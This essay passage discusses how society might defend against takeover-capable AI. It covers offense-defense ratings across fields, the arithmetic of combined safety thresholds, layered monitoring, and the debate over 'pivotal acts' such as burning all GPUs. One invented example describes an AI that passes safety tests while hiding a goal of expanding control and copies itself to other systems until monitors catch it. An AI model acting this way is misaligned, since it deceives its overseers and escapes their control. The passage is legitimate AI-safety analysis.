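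Short tasks make a defensive agent easier to control, but they can cause it to miss slow attacks. A person could compensate by also giving the agent some tasks that cover longer periods, such as reviewing the ownership of every supplier once a year. That works only against slow attacks that somebody has thought to look for.

### Four kinds of defence

The resources that matter in these arguments are very general, whereas real defenders work in particular fields. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, asked in which fields an AI that obeys its operators could hold off one powerful enough to take over the world. They rated the position in several of them:

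| Field | Who has the advantage now | How AI could help attackers | How AI could help defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer networks | Attackers, moderately | Finding and exploiting flaws; copying itself to new machines | Proving software correct; repairing flaws automatically |
| Biology | Attackers, strongly | Designing new pathogens quickly | Detecting outbreaks early; producing vaccines and treatments in many places |
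| Physical infrastructure | Depends on the situation | Controlling drones; inventing new weapons | Better surveillance; faster response; stronger buildings and equipment |
| Persuasion of the public | Unclear, perhaps attackers | Producing propaganda in huge quantities | Checking where material comes from; detecting manipulation |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Arguments tailored to a person's weaknesses | AI advisers that warn of manipulation |

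Barten and Martin call these ratings speculative, and they rest on judgement rather than measurement. They are more useful for showing what each outcome depends on. In biology, the outcome depends on whether defenders can detect a pathogen and respond faster than attackers can create one, and on whether the public would accept vaccines that spread from person to person. In computing, much depends on whether proofs can cover large programs and how quickly organisations adopt better defences. For persuasion, nobody knows whether AI can overcome strong convictions or whether an AI adviser could reliably protect someone.

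A standard is also harder to define in some fields than in others. A health agency can measure immunity and compare it with 1 − 1/*R*, and a hospital can count intrusions. It is much less clear what it would mean for 95% of citizens to be safe from manipulation, because someone would have to decide whether people had changed their minds for good reasons or bad ones.

A defensive AI also has to obey the law, because courts can hold its owners responsible, while a hostile AI can steal money, hack into data centres and hire people under false pretences. Barten and Martin compare several legal forms a defensive AI could take. A private security company could do little outside its clients' systems. A police force has wider powers, but only within its territory and once somebody breaks the law. An army or a secret service could act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. Legal defenders also have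 advantages, including public money, staff, credibility and help from the authorities. The restrictions would matter most against an AI that gained power without breaking any law, because the police would have no grounds to stop it.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes was more pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He argued that powerful, well-behaved AI would fail to stop dangerous AI in many scenarios, partly because attack is easier than defence and partly because people would not trust the well-behaved AI enough to let it act. He doubted that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem.

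### Whether satisfied thresholds add up

Suppose five agencies each protect one field, and each has a 95% chance of getting through the year without a disaster. If attackers try every field and the outcomes are independent, the chance of no disaster in any field is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Agencies that each stopped work on reaching 95% would therefore leave society as a whole well short of 95%. For society to reach 95%, each agency would need about 99%.

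If a single attacker can make only one attempt, the weakest field determines the country's chance of avoiding disaster. If all five fields are at 95%, that chance is 95%. If four are at 99.9% and one is at 80%, a well-informed attacker chooses the fifth, and the chance is 80% however much the other agencies improve. An agent that maximised the protection of its own field would then waste money. It makes more sense to have equal standards for equally serious disasters and a central body that can move resources to whichever field has fallen behind.

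Barten and Martin express this worry as the "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in one field, and winning there is enough to take over the world, then the defenders' strength in every other field doesn't help. This follows almost directly from what it means for one field to be enough, so the open question is which fields are enough. Barten and Martin suggest that a sufficiently deadly pathogen might qualify, while an outage of the appointment systems in every hospital clearly would not.

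They recommend several layers of imperfect defence, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. In their invented example, an AI that manages deliveries passes its safety tests while hiding a wish to expand its own control. It copies itself to other systems and exploits small flaws in warehouse equipment. Security software detects unusual traffic, a separate monitor detects the AI's heavy use of computing power, and people disconnect it. The example shows how layers could make up for each other's failures, but it is not evidence of how often this would work, because its writers chose what each layer would detect.

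Layers of defence help most when attackers must pass through them no matter which field they target. Suppose an independent system for detecting rogue AI stops nine out of ten attackers before they reach any of the five fields. Each field's chance of failure then drops from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance that all five hold rises from 77% to about 97.5%, without any change in the agencies' own standards. The gain disappears if an attacker can evade the shared system, so that system becomes the most attractive target.

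The calculation also assumes that there are five fields. No search can reveal every way to harm a society, whereas a hospital can find an unlisted machine by searching its own network. An agency cannot set a standard for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined. Fields also depend on one another. For example, a country that can normally contain an epidemic may fail during a power cut. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's work, thought that layered defences could hold off AI of roughly human ability, but not AI that plans and invents far better than people do. He expected the defences to provide months or years of extra safety. Barten replied that people should prepare for either attack or defence to win.

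### One task to end the threat

If ongoing defence eventually fails, one alternative is to remove the threat permanently. Yudkowsky makes this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). He expects that within about two years of the first developer gaining the power to destroy the world, five others will have it too. A safe but weak AI would not stop them. He concludes that the first developer has to use its AI for a "pivotal" act, one very large task that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

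His example is burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train and run AI. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would need to be. He argues that no weak and obviously safe act would be enough. If people could end the danger without a powerful AI, they could do so now. An AI that can do what they cannot must be capable enough to be dangerous itself.

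He sets a low safety standard. He would accept an AI that completed the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he considers the alternative much worse. The AI would be immensely capable, so it could still use extreme means to meet this standard.

Burning every GPU would be a worldwide job, and missing a few large data centres might be enough to fail. It also has no natural end date, although it sounds like a task in Yudkowsky's sense because there is a fixed number of chips to destroy. In the discussion of Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), a reader argued that governments would then treat the developer as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories, so the AI would have to be able to defeat every army and, in effect, govern the world. Another reader suggested tiny machines that would go on destroying GPUs indefinitely, but the first replied that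 people would design chips the machines did not recognise. In both scenarios, the AI would have to keep defending the result after the original GPUs were gone.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected even to planning such an act. He argued that a company that intended to disable its competitors by force would frighten them into working faster and taking more risks. It would have to hire people willing to violate other people's property and national borders, who might come to distrust one another. If the company obtained the necessary technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped them. Critch accepted that humanity might need ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, but thought AI developers should not build them. Developers could instead show outsiders what their systems can do and help governments regulate AI.

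One reader answered that such demonstrations had not worked for gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The world has not banned this research, even though its risks are easier to understand than AI's and there is less money to be made from it. He thought a single developer was far more likely to succeed than an agreement among all the major governments, even allowing for the hostility the developer would provoke. Critch could therefore be right about legitimacy without offering a workable alternative. But the reader gave no evidence for his estimate either, and it leaves out the chance that an unauthorised act would itself go badly wrong.

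In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many states and companies could each carry out part of the change. His simplified example was an "immune system" for AI, made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that would disable computers running rogue AI with electromagnetic pulses. This should cause less alarm than one company acting alone, because the change would happen piece by piece and with consent.

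Yudkowsky replied that this only sounded less frightening because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and use force against countries that refused. Other readers noted that software complicated enough to recognise rogue AI would probably be complicated enough to hack, and asked what would happen when it made a mistake. If it watched a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in a million each year, it would destroy 1,000 harmless computers a year, some of them perhaps in hospitals. The immune system would also need operators, repairs and updates for as long as anyone could build a dangerous AI.

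A comment on *Pivotal acts means something specific* criticises the whole approach, arguing that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic interventions. It adds that the idea of a pivotal act replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. Aviation supports this view, since flying became safe through thousands of small improvements rather than through one decisive act. Yudkowsky would object that the aviation industry could learn from each crash, whereas humanity might not survive its first serious failure with AI.

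Smallpox eradication is the nearest real example of a decisive task that ended a threat. Many countries carried it out together, including the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The task was finite because almost nobody wanted the virus to survive, and because a virus that has died out does not come back unless someone releases or rebuilds it. Dangerous AI differs on both points. Companies and governments expect to profit from more powerful systems, so they have reasons to resist limits or cheat, and people who know how to build an AI can do so again whenever they have the chips.
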